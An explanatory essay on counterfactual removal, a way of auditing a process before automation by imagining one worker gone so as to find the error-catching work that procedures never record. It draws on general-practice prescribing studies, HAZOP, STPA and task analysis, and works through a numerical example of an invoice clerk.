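# Counterfactual removal of humans as a method for finding hidden safety work

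## Human error correction that procedures do not record

Counterfactual removal is a way of examining a process before automating it. An analyst imagines the process running without one of the people involved and asks what would go wrong. The aim is to find the errors that this person has been stopping, perhaps without anyone else noticing. This is useful because people at work prevent and repair many errors that no written procedure mentions.

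*Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2011) draws on 395 hours of observation at four UK general practices to describe how staff handled repeat prescriptions, which patients can renew without seeing a doctor. At one practice, called Clover in the paper, a patient telephoned to ask for more co-codamol, a painkiller that contains codeine. The clerk who took the call saw a note on her screen about possible over-use of the drug. She remembered that a doctor had recently raised the patient's allowance from 100 tablets to 200, said she would have to ask the doctor again, and began typing the query. An administrator who was coding patient records nearby overheard and called across the room that she should first check for anything from the out-of-hours service, because the patient had made an urgent medication request there at the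 weekend. The clerk found nothing in the record. They concluded that nobody had yet scanned in the service's letter, and the clerk left herself a note to return to the request later that day.

Swinglehurst and colleagues do not report how the request ended, so it is not certain that the administrator prevented a double supply. If a project team automated this job from the written protocol, the software would check the request against the repeat list, read the warning and send a query to the doctor, much as the clerk was doing. The doctor would then decide from a record with no trace of the weekend request. The same team might separately automate the coding of records without seeing any connection to prescribing, and so remove the one person in earshot who knew about the weekend request. An audit that covered only people with a formal role in prescribing could also miss the administrator,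 who had none.

Although the details of this incident were unusual, staff often handled similar problems. More than half of the requests researchers observed did not match the electronic list, usually because the drug, dose or timing differed, and staff had to judge what to do with them. Doctors were often unaware of this work. The study covered only four practices, all of which had agreed to be observed, so it gives limited grounds for generalising. However, a later systematic review, *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, also found that receptionists were pivotal to safe care, often without recognition or support.

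### Two descriptions of a job

Hidden safety work is the error prevention, detection and repair that people do but that procedures, job descriptions and records do not show. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is what managers, designers and written procedures say should happen under normal conditions, from work-as-done, which is what people actually do under real conditions, including the adjustments those conditions require. Hidden safety work is part of work-as-done but missing from work-as-imagined.

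At Clover, one of the four practices, a doctor had written the official protocol by condensing a much longer folder of notes that the administrative staff had collected on the job. The staff kept working from the folder. Beech's protocol went further by instructing receptionists to refer to a doctor "any aspect of the request that you are not sure about". That instruction records some of the hidden work, but most of the skill is in knowing what should make a receptionist unsure, which the instruction leaves out.

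Workers, like managers, can imagine the work differently from how it is done. Staff readily gave Swinglehurst and colleagues consistent descriptions of the routine, but the researchers then watched them work in more varied ways than they had described. An analyst who interviews workers instead of reading the manual may therefore still record work-as-imagined.

Hollnagel and colleagues also claim that clinical work has no natural components, and that good and bad outcomes alike come from people continually adjusting to one another. If so, it is unclear what it means for the audit to subtract one person and hold everything else still. Without the clerk at Clover, for example, the administrator would have had no telephone conversation to overhear. Hollnagel and colleagues argue for this view in their white paper but do not test it. They also accept that well-engineered settings need fewer adjustments,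 so the objection is probably stronger in some workplaces than in others.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some hidden work stays hidden because the person who does it cannot describe it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the idea its best-known form, summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

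Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that a cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and not to the many small muscular acts she relies on. She can therefore keep her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it, and concentrating on the separate movements spoils her performance. He extends the argument to judgment. A doctor recognising a disease, or anyone recognising a face, relies on clues that they can list only vaguely. Polanyi grants that outside observers can recover some of the parts, as motion studies do, but he thinks the result is always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment of a skill must still discover the knack of combining them.

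He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. An experienced clerk might likewise, when interviewed, sincerely report a warning sign that is not the one she uses. A designer who built that sign into the software would have a wrong specification that looked complete.

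Much hidden safety work, however, relies on knowledge that people can put into words. The administrator at Clover knew one fact about one patient and stated it in a sentence. Nobody had written it down because nobody had needed it before that telephone call. A good question can bring out this sort of knowledge, while finding a cue that the expert cannot name may require observation or experiment.

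### Why averted failures leave few records

Errors that someone stops before they cause an accident usually go unreported. According to Hollnagel and colleagues, this is because regulators require detailed accounts of accidents and incidents, which organisations collect in large databases, but no comparable rule requires anyone to study work that went well. If a process fails once in 10,000 times, the other 9,999 go largely unexamined.

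In *What are incident reports telling us?*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They found 12,567 prescribing errors and classed 539 as clinically important because they were likely to harm a patient. The records contained evidence that staff had detected 118 of the 539, but only seven of the 539 were reported in the hospitals' incident systems. At least 111 of the errors that staff detected therefore had no incident report.

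The auditors found 118 of the catches in patients' charts, so an analyst looking for hidden work will find far more there than in incident reports. Staff also missed errors. The auditors found no sign that anyone had detected the remaining 421 (78%), although Macquarie University's account of the study notes that staff may have caught some of these without writing anything down. The true detection rate is therefore at least 22%, and the charts cannot show how much higher it was.

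Accident statistics can mislead people who are deciding whether a process needs humans. According to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, analyses of aviation accidents implicate human error in up to 80% of cases, and proponents of more automation have used that figure to justify a much smaller role for human operators, or none. The figure covers only flights that ended badly. It leaves out flights that ended well because a pilot stepped in, which observers have to count separately.

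Workers have their own reasons for not reporting problems. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and noted 194 failures in the delivery of care. They classed 166 of these as problems, such as missing supplies or information, and 28 as errors, so the study is better evidence about workarounds than about catching mistakes. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient, told nobody and did not look into the cause. Eight of the nine hospitals were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Nurses took satisfaction in getting around obstacles, had little spare time, and wanted to keep their reputation for coping.

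Staff attitudes also discourage the reporting of near misses, events that could have become accidents but that someone stopped or that happened to end well. Nurses in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* regarded near misses as part of the daily routine and so saw nothing to report. In the workshops and interviews behind *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a review of earlier studies, pharmacy staff said they forgot to report when the shop was full and feared that a long list of near misses would get their pharmacy blacklisted. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how safe and easy it is to file one. Of the two Sydney hospitals, the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors at audit.

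### Five kinds of hidden correction

The corrections that these researchers describe fall into five kinds, and a single incident often contains several.

Correcting an error starts with noticing that an input is odd. *Attempting to protect self and patient*, a study of how intensive care nurses recover from errors, describes the process as starting with watching the patient, the surroundings and the activity around the bed. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, staff said front-line clinicians were the main means of detecting errors caused by the electronic medication system. Pharmacists found them when reviewing orders, and nurses found them when checking a drug before giving it. A procedure would list both checks but would be less likely to explain how to recognise a wrong order. Some participants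 said nurses struggled with this because they had to infer what the prescriber had intended from what the system displayed.

*Filling in missing context* means supplying a fact that the process needs and the record lacks. At the practice called Dale, a receptionist received a request for tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that was not on the patient's repeat list or among her past drugs. The receptionist saw from an empty box the patient had stapled to the form that a hospital pharmacy had supplied the drug. She prepared the prescription for a doctor to sign, confident that the doctor would. Her inference was reasonable, but Swinglehurst and colleagues point out that asking doctors to endorse what a receptionist has already started could allow serious errors.

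*Pausing or refusing* means holding back a doubtful item until somebody resolves the doubt. The Clover clerk did this by writing herself a note. At the fourth practice, Elm, receptionists attached sticky notes reading "OK to give?" to prescriptions. The doctor could not tell from the note how much effort the receptionist had typically already put into solving the problem.

*Repairing downstream* means correcting an error or omission from an earlier stage. Tucker and Edmondson saw nurses correct mistakes left by the previous shift, such as a wrong diet in the computer system. *Error recovery in a hospital pharmacy* (Kanse, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2006) studied 31 near misses and concluded that support for unplanned recovery was essential for problems that procedures did not cover.

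*Warning others* means telling someone who can prevent the next error. After a new intensive care nurse wrongly left a specialised bed on an oncology ward, an oncology nurse phoned the new nurse's manager to prevent a repeat. Tucker and Edmondson describe this as unusual behaviour, and the nurse began the call by apologising. Differences in rank can prevent warnings altogether. A clerk at Clover had learned on a course that potentially addictive drugs should not generally be on the repeat list. She often saw them there but did not feel able to raise it with the doctors.

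People also let errors pass. Receptionists at Beech usually dismissed the computer's over-use alerts by pressing the return key, and said they would act only when use exceeded 175% of the prescribed amount. An audit that credited them with stopping every case of over-use would overstate the protection they provided. Auditors have to check how often a person stops an error as well as which errors the person could stop.

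### What changes when AI agents take over

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several actions towards a goal without a human directing every step. Earlier office software, like the prescribing systems in the four practices, left people between the steps. An agent that runs a whole workflow can remove all of those people at once, along with the work they did to notice and fix errors.

This worries the safety researcher David Woods, among others. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he observes that people are delegating more authority to more capable software, which makes the consequences larger when it misbehaves. He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world as their model represents it but cannot detect that the real world is different. An agent working from Clover's record would have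 been in that position unless something had led it to suspect a missing letter.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that AI systems can weaken the human and organisational mechanisms that would have caught their errors, and that a model with access to tools turns small mistakes into altered data, changed permissions or irreversible transactions. It recommends that safety reviews establish whether a system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors before anyone counts faster output as progress. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not show how common the damage is. One measure it proposes is the share of materially wrong outputs that are corrected before anyone acts on them. An organisation could track this share after introducing an agent, but it would need the same figure for the old process to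 learn whether correction had got worse, and incident systems like those in Sydney would be little help in providing it.

Counterfactual removal is an attempt to fill that gap with little effort, by imagining people's absence before they have gone. The question is whether this reveals hidden safety work reliably enough to predict what automation will break. The natural measure is the audit's recall. This is the share of failures, whether they occurred later or were found by other methods, that the audit had listed. It may not be high, because the analyst must picture losing something that managers may not know about and the worker may misdescribe, and because automation also brings other changes. But much of this work is like the administrator's warning at Clover, which anyone could have learned about by asking the right person the right question.

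## How the audit works, step by step

There appears to be no standard protocol called counterfactual removal. In June 2018 Brian Smith, a human-systems researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked a mailing list of system-safety engineers how to quantify what people contribute to aviation safety, and whether other industries had found a way. His having to ask suggests that there was probably no method in general use. One reply, from the safety consultant Peter Bishop (2018), in *HC2AS*, gave an example but no method. Bishop knew of a funds transfer system whose software caused a problem every day or so, but which never lost any money because people analysed and fixed each problem as it came up. He added that a naive observer might credit the computer alone for that record.

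Anyone running the audit has to assemble it from older kinds of hazard analysis. The six-step version below uses the example of a clerk who approves suppliers' invoices for payment.

1. Choose the person to remove and the boundary of the process. For the clerk, the process might run from the arrival of an invoice to the moment the money leaves the bank. The boundary should take in people who repair the process as well as those who appear in its workflow. In Bishop's example, an analyst who looked only at the staff entering transfers could have missed whoever was fixing the software.
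2. List the inputs that reach this person and the errors they may contain. An invoice may be a duplicate, charge for goods that never arrived, or carry a fraudster's bank details. Some errors start inside the company, such as a purchase order with the wrong price. The clerk's own mistakes belong on the list too.
3. Delete the person. The analyst has to state what happens to the clerk's work afterwards, because the result depends heavily on whether nobody does it, someone does only what the procedure requires, or a particular machine takes over.
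4. Trace each error forward until something else stops it or it does harm. An honest supplier may return a duplicate payment, and the monthly bank reconciliation may reveal another. Both are worth less than a catch before payment, since by then the money has gone and may not come back.
5. Record what had been stopping the error. It might be a rule in the accounting software, a line in the procedure, or the clerk's memory that one supplier sends reminders that look like new invoices. Where the only entry is something the clerk does without instruction, the analyst has found hidden safety work. A blank entry means either that nothing stops the error or that the analyst has not yet found out what does.
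6. Decide whether to keep, redesign or replace the check. The company could keep a person on invoices with changed bank details, redesign the ordering system so that each order accepts only one invoice, or write the reminder rule into the new software.

More than one person should do this. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) warn that analysts using the same technique on the same task often make different predictions. *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, their survey of techniques for a British defence research centre, also found that pooling several analysts' work improved results, because one person spots errors that another misses. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that if an AI model contributes, people should finish their own list before they see the model's, because a ready-made list narrows what they look for next. The argument is based on a mathematical model and earlier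 research into how people defer to automation, and Siddique does not test it on real audits.

### Established methods with similar steps

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the late 1960s, when its plants had grown too large for engineers to rely on learning from past accidents. A team including operators, designers and engineers goes through the process one step at a time and applies short guidewords to each step, such as "not done", "more than" or "later than". For every deviation these suggest, the leader asks what it would mean, whether and how it could happen, whether the consequences would be significant, and which features of the plant already deal with them. The last two questions correspond closely to steps 4 and 5 of the audit.

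In a later variant, Human Error HAZOP, the team applies ten guidewords to what people do. The team also notes any recovery path, meaning something the operator could still do after the error to avoid the consequences. A team could audit the clerk by applying "not done" to each of the clerk's tasks. This method has a weakness, because the team needs a list of tasks before it starts. If nobody has written down that the clerk recognises misleading reminders, the team won't apply a guideword to that task.

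A related technique, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), uses a table with a recovery column, where the analyst enters a later step at which someone could correct the error, or "None". In an analysis of programming a video recorder that Salmon and colleagues reproduce, a user who forgets to insert the cassette can recover at a later step, but one who forgets to check the clock cannot. The analyst also rates an error's probability as low if it has never been known to occur. Applying that rule in the audit could badly mislead the analyst. If the clerk has quietly corrected a certain supplier's invoices for years, nobody else may know that they are ever wrong, and the analyst would rate a weekly error as rare.

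Regulators' definitions can have the same effect. NOPSEMA's *Critical task analysis* (2017), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, defines critical tasks as activities that people are "expected to perform as barriers" against an incident. A check that no manager expects anyone to perform falls outside that definition, even if it prevents incidents.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the other end. The analyst first lists the losses that the organisation wants to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

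- The controller does not provide it when it is needed.
- The controller provides it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The running example is an aircraft's automatic brake. Failing to brake after landing is unsafe, and so is braking during a normal take-off. The flight crew's responsibilities include monitoring the automatic brake and braking by hand if it malfunctions. An analyst who deleted the crew from the diagram would see at once that nobody had that responsibility.

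STPA may therefore find some hidden work that HAZOP would miss. An analyst who starts from the loss "the company pays a fraudster" asks who would hold back such a payment. If the documents name no one, yet the company has not been losing money to fraudsters, the analyst has reason to ask the clerk why. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. However, Leveson devised STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for those comparisons. STPA also takes skill to apply consistently. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a more formal version of the last stage, in which analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. This version was more rigorous and repeatable but took longer to teach.

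According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analysts can use the method early in design or on a system already in service. An audit is far more useful early, because the clerk is still there to answer questions.

Leveson and Thomas also warn that examining parts of a system separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and if there are no feedback loops. This applies to the audit because people do not reliably meet these conditions. Buyers who know that the clerk will query a vague purchase order may write clearer ones, and they may stop once the clerk has gone. Their behavior illustrates the objection by Hollnagel and colleagues that clinical work has no natural components to subtract. An analyst can partly address the objection by asking what each colleague inside the boundary would start or stop doing after the removal.

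The most similar numerical method is human reliability analysis, which comes from the nuclear industry. The procedure in Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* estimates the likelihood of each human error, then the likelihood that it will go undetected or uncorrected, and then the consequences if it does. The handbook uses the term "recovery factor" for anything that prevents an error from doing harm or compensates for it, such as a coworker's check that catches a technician's mistake in calibrating an instrument.

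Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through an example in which operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant. Three licensed operators would be in the control room by then, but the first calculation counts the actions of only one. The analysts then add the effect of a second. The first calculation is in effect a counterfactual removal of the second operator, and the difference between the two results estimates that operator's contribution.

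The method mostly covers errors in following written or spoken instructions, and only occasionally covers acts outside the procedures. This makes it much easier to estimate the contribution of an official second checker than that of a colleague who happens to overhear a telephone call. Bell and Swain also acknowledge that most of their error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Auditors of an accounts office would have to extrapolate even further or collect their own figures.

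### The invoice clerk in numbers

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. The written procedure requires the clerk to compare each invoice with its purchase order, which catches half of the wrong invoices and leaves 100. The clerk catches 80% of those through undocumented judgment, leaving 20. The clerk also introduces errors into 10 correct invoices, for example by mistyping an amount after the checks are complete. In total, 30 wrong payments go out each month.

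Suppose the company now automates only the documented check, and the software performs it without mistakes. This eliminates the clerk's 10 slips, but nobody catches the 80 errors that the clerk used to catch outside the written procedure. Wrong payments rise from 30 to 100 a month, even though the software does everything the procedure requires.

The number of hidden catches is:

hidden catches = N × e × (1 − d) × t

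Here N is the number of items, e is the share that arrive wrong, d is the share of wrong items that the documented check catches, and t is the share of the remaining wrong items that the person's undocumented judgment catches. For the clerk, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80. Subtracting the 10 errors the clerk adds gives the net increase of 70.

An analyst can often decide without knowing t precisely. After the documented check, 100 wrong invoices remain, so the clerk's judgment has to catch only 10 of them to make up for the 10 that the clerk spoils. If t is above 10%, automating only the documented check will increase the number of wrong payments. To match the present total of 30 wrong payments, software that added no errors of its own would have to catch 85% of wrong invoices, compared with the 50% that the written procedure catches.

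Estimating e is harder. If the company logs the 100 invoices that fail the documented check and eventually hears about all 30 wrong payments, its records contain 130 errors. The true number is 210, because the clerk corrected another 80 without telling anyone, and those are the errors the audit is meant to find. A company that estimated e from its complaints alone would get about 0.3% and conclude that its suppliers hardly ever make mistakes.

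Counting errors also gives each one equal weight. If 79 of the clerk's 80 catches save £50 each and the other stops a £40,000 payment to a fraudster, that catch saves about ten times as much as the rest combined. Where costs differ this much, the analyst should apply the formula to each type of error, multiply each result by the cost of that type, and add up the totals. Rough figures will do for small errors, but a rare and expensive one should have its own row and discussion.

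### Who takes the clerk's place

The increase from 30 to 100 depends on imagining that something still performs the documented check. Different assumptions lead to very different answers.

| Who does the clerk's work | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|
| The clerk, as now | 30 |
| Nobody | 200 |
| Someone who follows the written procedure and does nothing else | 100 |
| A specified machine (one possible design) | 85 |

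If nobody does the work and invoices go straight to payment, which is the "not done" case in HAZOP, all 200 wrong ones get through. That count measures the total value of checking, but it includes errors that any competent replacement for the clerk would also catch. The result also depends on what happens by default when approval is missing. If the bank will not release money without the clerk's approval, removing the clerk stops every payment, and the company notices because suppliers complain within days. Removal does the most damage where items pass unless someone objects, because nothing draws attention to the missing check.

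The strict rule-follower separates documented work from hidden work. Moving from nobody to the rule-follower prevents 100 wrong payments, which is the value of the written procedure. Moving from the rule-follower to the clerk prevents another 70, which is the value of everything the clerk does beyond the procedure, minus the clerk's own mistakes. An analyst looking for hidden safety work should therefore start with the comparison between the rule-follower and the clerk. It also requires no knowledge of the software, so the audit can begin before anyone has chosen a product.

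Deciding whether to automate, however, requires the third comparison. Suppose the proposed machine performs the documented check and also compares each invoice with two years of past payments. It catches 40 of the remaining 100 wrong invoices but misreads 25 correct ones, so 85 wrong payments go out. The misreadings are a new kind of failure that depends on the replacement's design, so an analyst who considered only what the clerk catches would not have listed them.

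The same three assumptions lead to different outcomes at Clover, the general practice where an administrator overheard a clerk discussing a request for painkillers. If nobody had answered the telephone, the patient would probably have rung again. A strict rule-follower would have missed the weekend request. Software with a direct link to the out-of-hours service might have done better than the clerk by finding that request before anyone scanned in the letter.

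### When two checks miss the same errors

In the formula, t applies only to errors that the documented check has missed. Suppose the company tests the clerk's judgment on a random sample of all wrong invoices, and the clerk catches 80%. That sample includes many errors that the documented check would have caught, so t may not be 80%.

The clerk's judgment would miss 40 of the 200 wrong invoices if applied to all of them, and the documented check misses 100. If the two sets of misses are independent, half of the clerk's 40 fall among the check's 100, so 20 errors escape and the clerk makes 80 hidden catches, as before. If all 40 fall among the 100, 40 errors escape and the clerk makes only 60 hidden catches. If none do, no errors escape and the clerk makes 100. The two test scores are therefore consistent with anywhere from 60 to 100 hidden catches.

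The lower half of that range is more likely when some errors are hard for both checks to catch. Suppose 100 of the wrong invoices contain obvious mistakes and 100 contain subtle ones. The documented check catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, an average of 50%. The clerk's judgment catches 95% and 65%, an average of 80%. The documented check lets through 10 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes, and the clerk then misses about 32 of these, compared with the 20 expected from multiplying the average miss rates. The true value of t is therefore 68%. The difference arises because both checks miss more of the subtle mistakes, even though neither check influences the other. Two checks can also fail together because they use the same information. For example, if a buyer enters the wrong price on a purchase order and both checks compare the invoice with that order, both can miss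 the error.

Human reliability analysts call this dependence. Bell and Swain distinguish five levels, from zero to complete. If a second person working alone would make the error at most 1% of the time, they put the chance that this person also fails at 5% under low dependence, 15% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence. In their coolant example, they assumed high dependence between the two control room operators. One would be busy on the telephone directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant and would mostly trust the other to work the panels correctly, so they judged that he would catch the other's errors about half the time. These percentages come from expert judgment and do not apply to someone with a miss rate as high as the clerk's, but they show how little protection a second checker who trusts the first may give.

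The issue also arises when organisations add an AI model as a second checker. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that if a laboratory researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, both will miss only 6%. That figure is 20% multiplied by 30%, which is valid only if the two miss hazards independently. It could be as high as 20% if the assistant misses every hazard the researcher misses. Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the main danger, especially when people defer to the model uncritically, but the calculation leaves them out.

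The practical remedy is to measure t directly. The analyst can collect invoices that have already passed the documented check, have someone examine them thoroughly, and count how many of the wrong ones the clerk stops. This takes more work than a test on a random sample of errors, but it requires no assumption about how the two checks overlap.

### Recall, precision and a fair test

A good audit needs both high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of actual failures that the audit had listed, and precision is the share of listed failures that actually occurred. Suppose the audit of the clerk lists 12 kinds of failure. In the year after automation, 10 kinds occur, 6 of which were on the list. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

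It is easy to improve either precision or recall by letting the other fall. A list of several hundred vague worries would have high recall, but the design team could not act on it. A list with one obvious entry might have perfect precision but miss everything else. Low recall is usually more dangerous in safety work, though false alarms take time away from real problems.

Siddique defines the quality of a hazard analysis as the number of safety issues it identifies divided by the number that exist, which is its recall. Nobody can verify this figure before a system goes into use, because unforeseen kinds of failure become apparent only through incidents, sometimes years later. Any estimate of an audit's recall is therefore provisional and will probably fall as more failures are discovered.

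Siddique cites some research relevant to precision. One team tested four AI models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models wrote made sense. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Newer models would probably do better. Neither figure measures how many hazards the models missed.

A fair test of the audit would need predictions that the team writes down and dates before automation. Each should name the error, how it gets through and its consequence, because a prediction like "some payments will go wrong" would match almost any outcome. After the change, people who have not seen the predictions should look for failures by examining a sample of payments in full. They can't rely on complaints or the usual reports, because the company has just removed the person most likely to notice a problem.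 Someone else should then match the failures to the predictions, using rules agreed in advance. It would also help if a second team spent the same number of hours on an ordinary HAZOP of the written procedure. Otherwise, no one could tell whether any benefit came from imagining the clerk's absence or just from thinking carefully about invoices for a week.

If the company acts on the audit's predictions, they become harder to check. When a team predicts that fraudulent bank details will get through and the company therefore keeps a person on those invoices, the failure never happens and the prediction looks like a false alarm. One solution is to run the software alongside the clerk for a trial period. The software records which invoices it would have paid, and the company counts the wrong ones among them. The clerk still examines every invoice, so the test doesn't cause any wrong payments.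 The trial would miss changes in other people's behaviour that happen only once the clerk has gone, such as buyers becoming careless.

Rare failures require a long trial. A failure that affects one invoice in 100,000 would occur about once every 10 months at this company. There is a 74% chance that it would not occur during a three-month trial, and a correct prediction would then count against the audit. A 95% chance of observing it at least once would require a trial of about 30 months. For failures that rare, inserting realistic test invoices may be better than waiting for real ones.

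Salmon and colleagues cite a 1996 study that ran a similar test. Chris Baber and Neville Stanton used human error techniques to predict the mistakes people would make with public technology such as ticket machines, then compared the predictions with what users did. Salmon and colleagues describe the number of such validation studies as very limited given how many techniques there are, and blame the cost, the time and the difficulty of getting access to real systems. Baber and Stanton also had an easier task than an auditor would, because they could watch people using an existing machine. The auditor has to predict what will happen in a process that nobody has yet run without the clerk.

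## What task analysis captures and what experts leave out

The audit can remove only work that appears in its description of the job. Analysts produce this description using task analysis, a family of methods that break a job into goals, steps, decisions and cues. Some of these methods record far more of a person's judgment than others. A few small studies of surgeons have measured how much experts leave out when they explain their own work.

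### Goals, sub-goals and plans

Hierarchical task analysis begins with the overall goal of a job. The analyst divides it into sub-goals, divides those again where more detail would help, and adds plans that set the order of the sub-goals and the conditions for pursuing them. Suppose the invoice clerk receives an invoice with new bank details for a familiar supplier. The analyst might write:

- 0: Pay what the company owes into the right account. Plan: do 1 and 2. If the bank details have changed, do 3. Then do 4.
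- 1: Find the purchase order.
- 2: Compare the invoice with the order and with the supplier's record.
- 3: Confirm the new bank details. Plan: do 3.1. If the supplier confirms the change, do 3.2.
- 3.1: Telephone the supplier.
- 3.2: Update the supplier's record.
- 4: Approve the invoice or hold it.

The plans are the most useful part for the audit, because each "if" marks a point where somebody has to notice something. Deleting the clerk from sub-goal 3 raises the question of who would ring the supplier. But the list doesn't specify which number to ring, and a clerk who uses the one printed on a fraudulent invoice will reach the fraudster. It also doesn't cover invoices that make the clerk uneasy even though every detail matches.

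John Annett and Keith Duncan, who devised the method in the 1960s, advised analysts to stop dividing a task once the probability of failure multiplied by its cost was acceptably low. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake that the clerk has been quietly correcting will look unlikely, as it does in SHERPA's probability ratings, so the analyst will stop one level above the step where the clerk corrects it.

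Task analysis works best for procedures with a fairly fixed order. In *A hierarchical task analysis of cricothyroidotomy procedure*, Demirel, Butler and colleagues used it to identify the critical steps in an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They wanted these steps for a virtual training simulator.

### Interviews about cues and decisions

Cognitive task analysis uses structured interviews and observation to draw out an expert's judgments and decisions. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides it into three phases: getting the knowledge from the expert, analysing it, and presenting it in a form other people can use.

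In the critical decision method, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, an interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult incident, and the two discuss it for up to two hours. They put the events in order, then go back through them to establish what the expert noticed, how the expert interpreted it and what the expert did. Laura Militello, who worked on the method at Klein's company, argues that when experts talk about an event they lived through, they can describe details they would otherwise struggle to put into words. But she acknowledges in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) that new interviewers often have trouble getting a suitable incident out of people.

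The US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use without long training, so Militello's team designed three shorter interviews, known together as applied cognitive task analysis. In the task diagram, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that require difficult thinking. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for brief examples of expertise, such as recognising an anomaly, improvising or compensating for unreliable equipment. The interviewer then asks which cues the expert used and what makes that part of the job hard. In the simulation interview, the expert works through an invented case and explains each judgment afterwards.

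The methods would produce quite different notes about the clerk and the changed bank details.

| Method | Question to the clerk | What the analyst might write down |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | What do you do, and in what order? | If the bank details have changed, telephone the supplier before approving. |
| Critical decision method | Tell me about an invoice that nearly fooled you. What did you notice first? | In March the clerk held an invoice that came a week early with an unusually formal email. The clerk rang the number in the old file and learned that the supplier had not sent it. |
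| Knowledge audit | Can you give an example of spotting that something was wrong when it looked normal? | Cues: timing and tone of the email. Hard for a new clerk, who does not know how this supplier usually writes. |
| Simulation interview | Here is an invoice. What would you do with it? | The clerk accepts the price but stops at the sender's address, and expects that a new colleague would approve the payment. |

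A designer who had only the first row might build software that calls whatever number is on the invoice. The other rows contain the cues that made the clerk suspicious, which suggest a specific failure for the audit to list.

For *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) interviewed four consultant surgeons in Edinburgh using the task diagram and the knowledge audit. They identified eleven demanding parts of the operation. One was assembling the team and equipment, which a procedure might cover in a line. The surgeons said they considered how sick the patient was, what complications to expect and whether the available staff were tired. They added that less experienced surgeons may not ask for more senior assistants, for fear of getting a bad reputation. An auditor could use that remark to predict what would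 happen if software drew up the rota.

Militello's team tested their interview methods with 23 psychology graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. The students interviewed firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians, and specialists rated the results. After a six-hour workshop, students could obtain accurate and relevant information about how the experts thought. This is encouraging evidence about the quality of the information such interviews collect, but the ratings did not measure recall, which depends on how much the interviews miss.

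Brown and colleagues suggest that researchers first ask whether the workplace is complex and uncertain enough to justify the method. Managers might well decide that an accounts office doesn't qualify, and so never commission interviews with a clerk who stops 80 wrong payments a month. A company is least likely to study the hidden judgments in jobs that look simple enough to automate.

### What surgeons left out while teaching

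Researchers at the University of Southern California have measured what surgeons leave out when they teach. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The team then interviewed the same surgeons, used their answers to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and counted how many of these each surgeon had mentioned on film.

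*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar comparison for cricothyrotomy, the emergency airway operation that Demirel and colleagues analysed. Three experts taught it on film and then gave interviews. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and produced a "gold standard" list of 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the three experts left out on average 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Overall, they left out an average of about 28 of the 46 steps, or 60%.

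The two studies are easiest to compare by the share that surgeons did describe while teaching.

| Procedure and surgeon | What to do | How to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Colonoscopy, surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Colonoscopy, surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |
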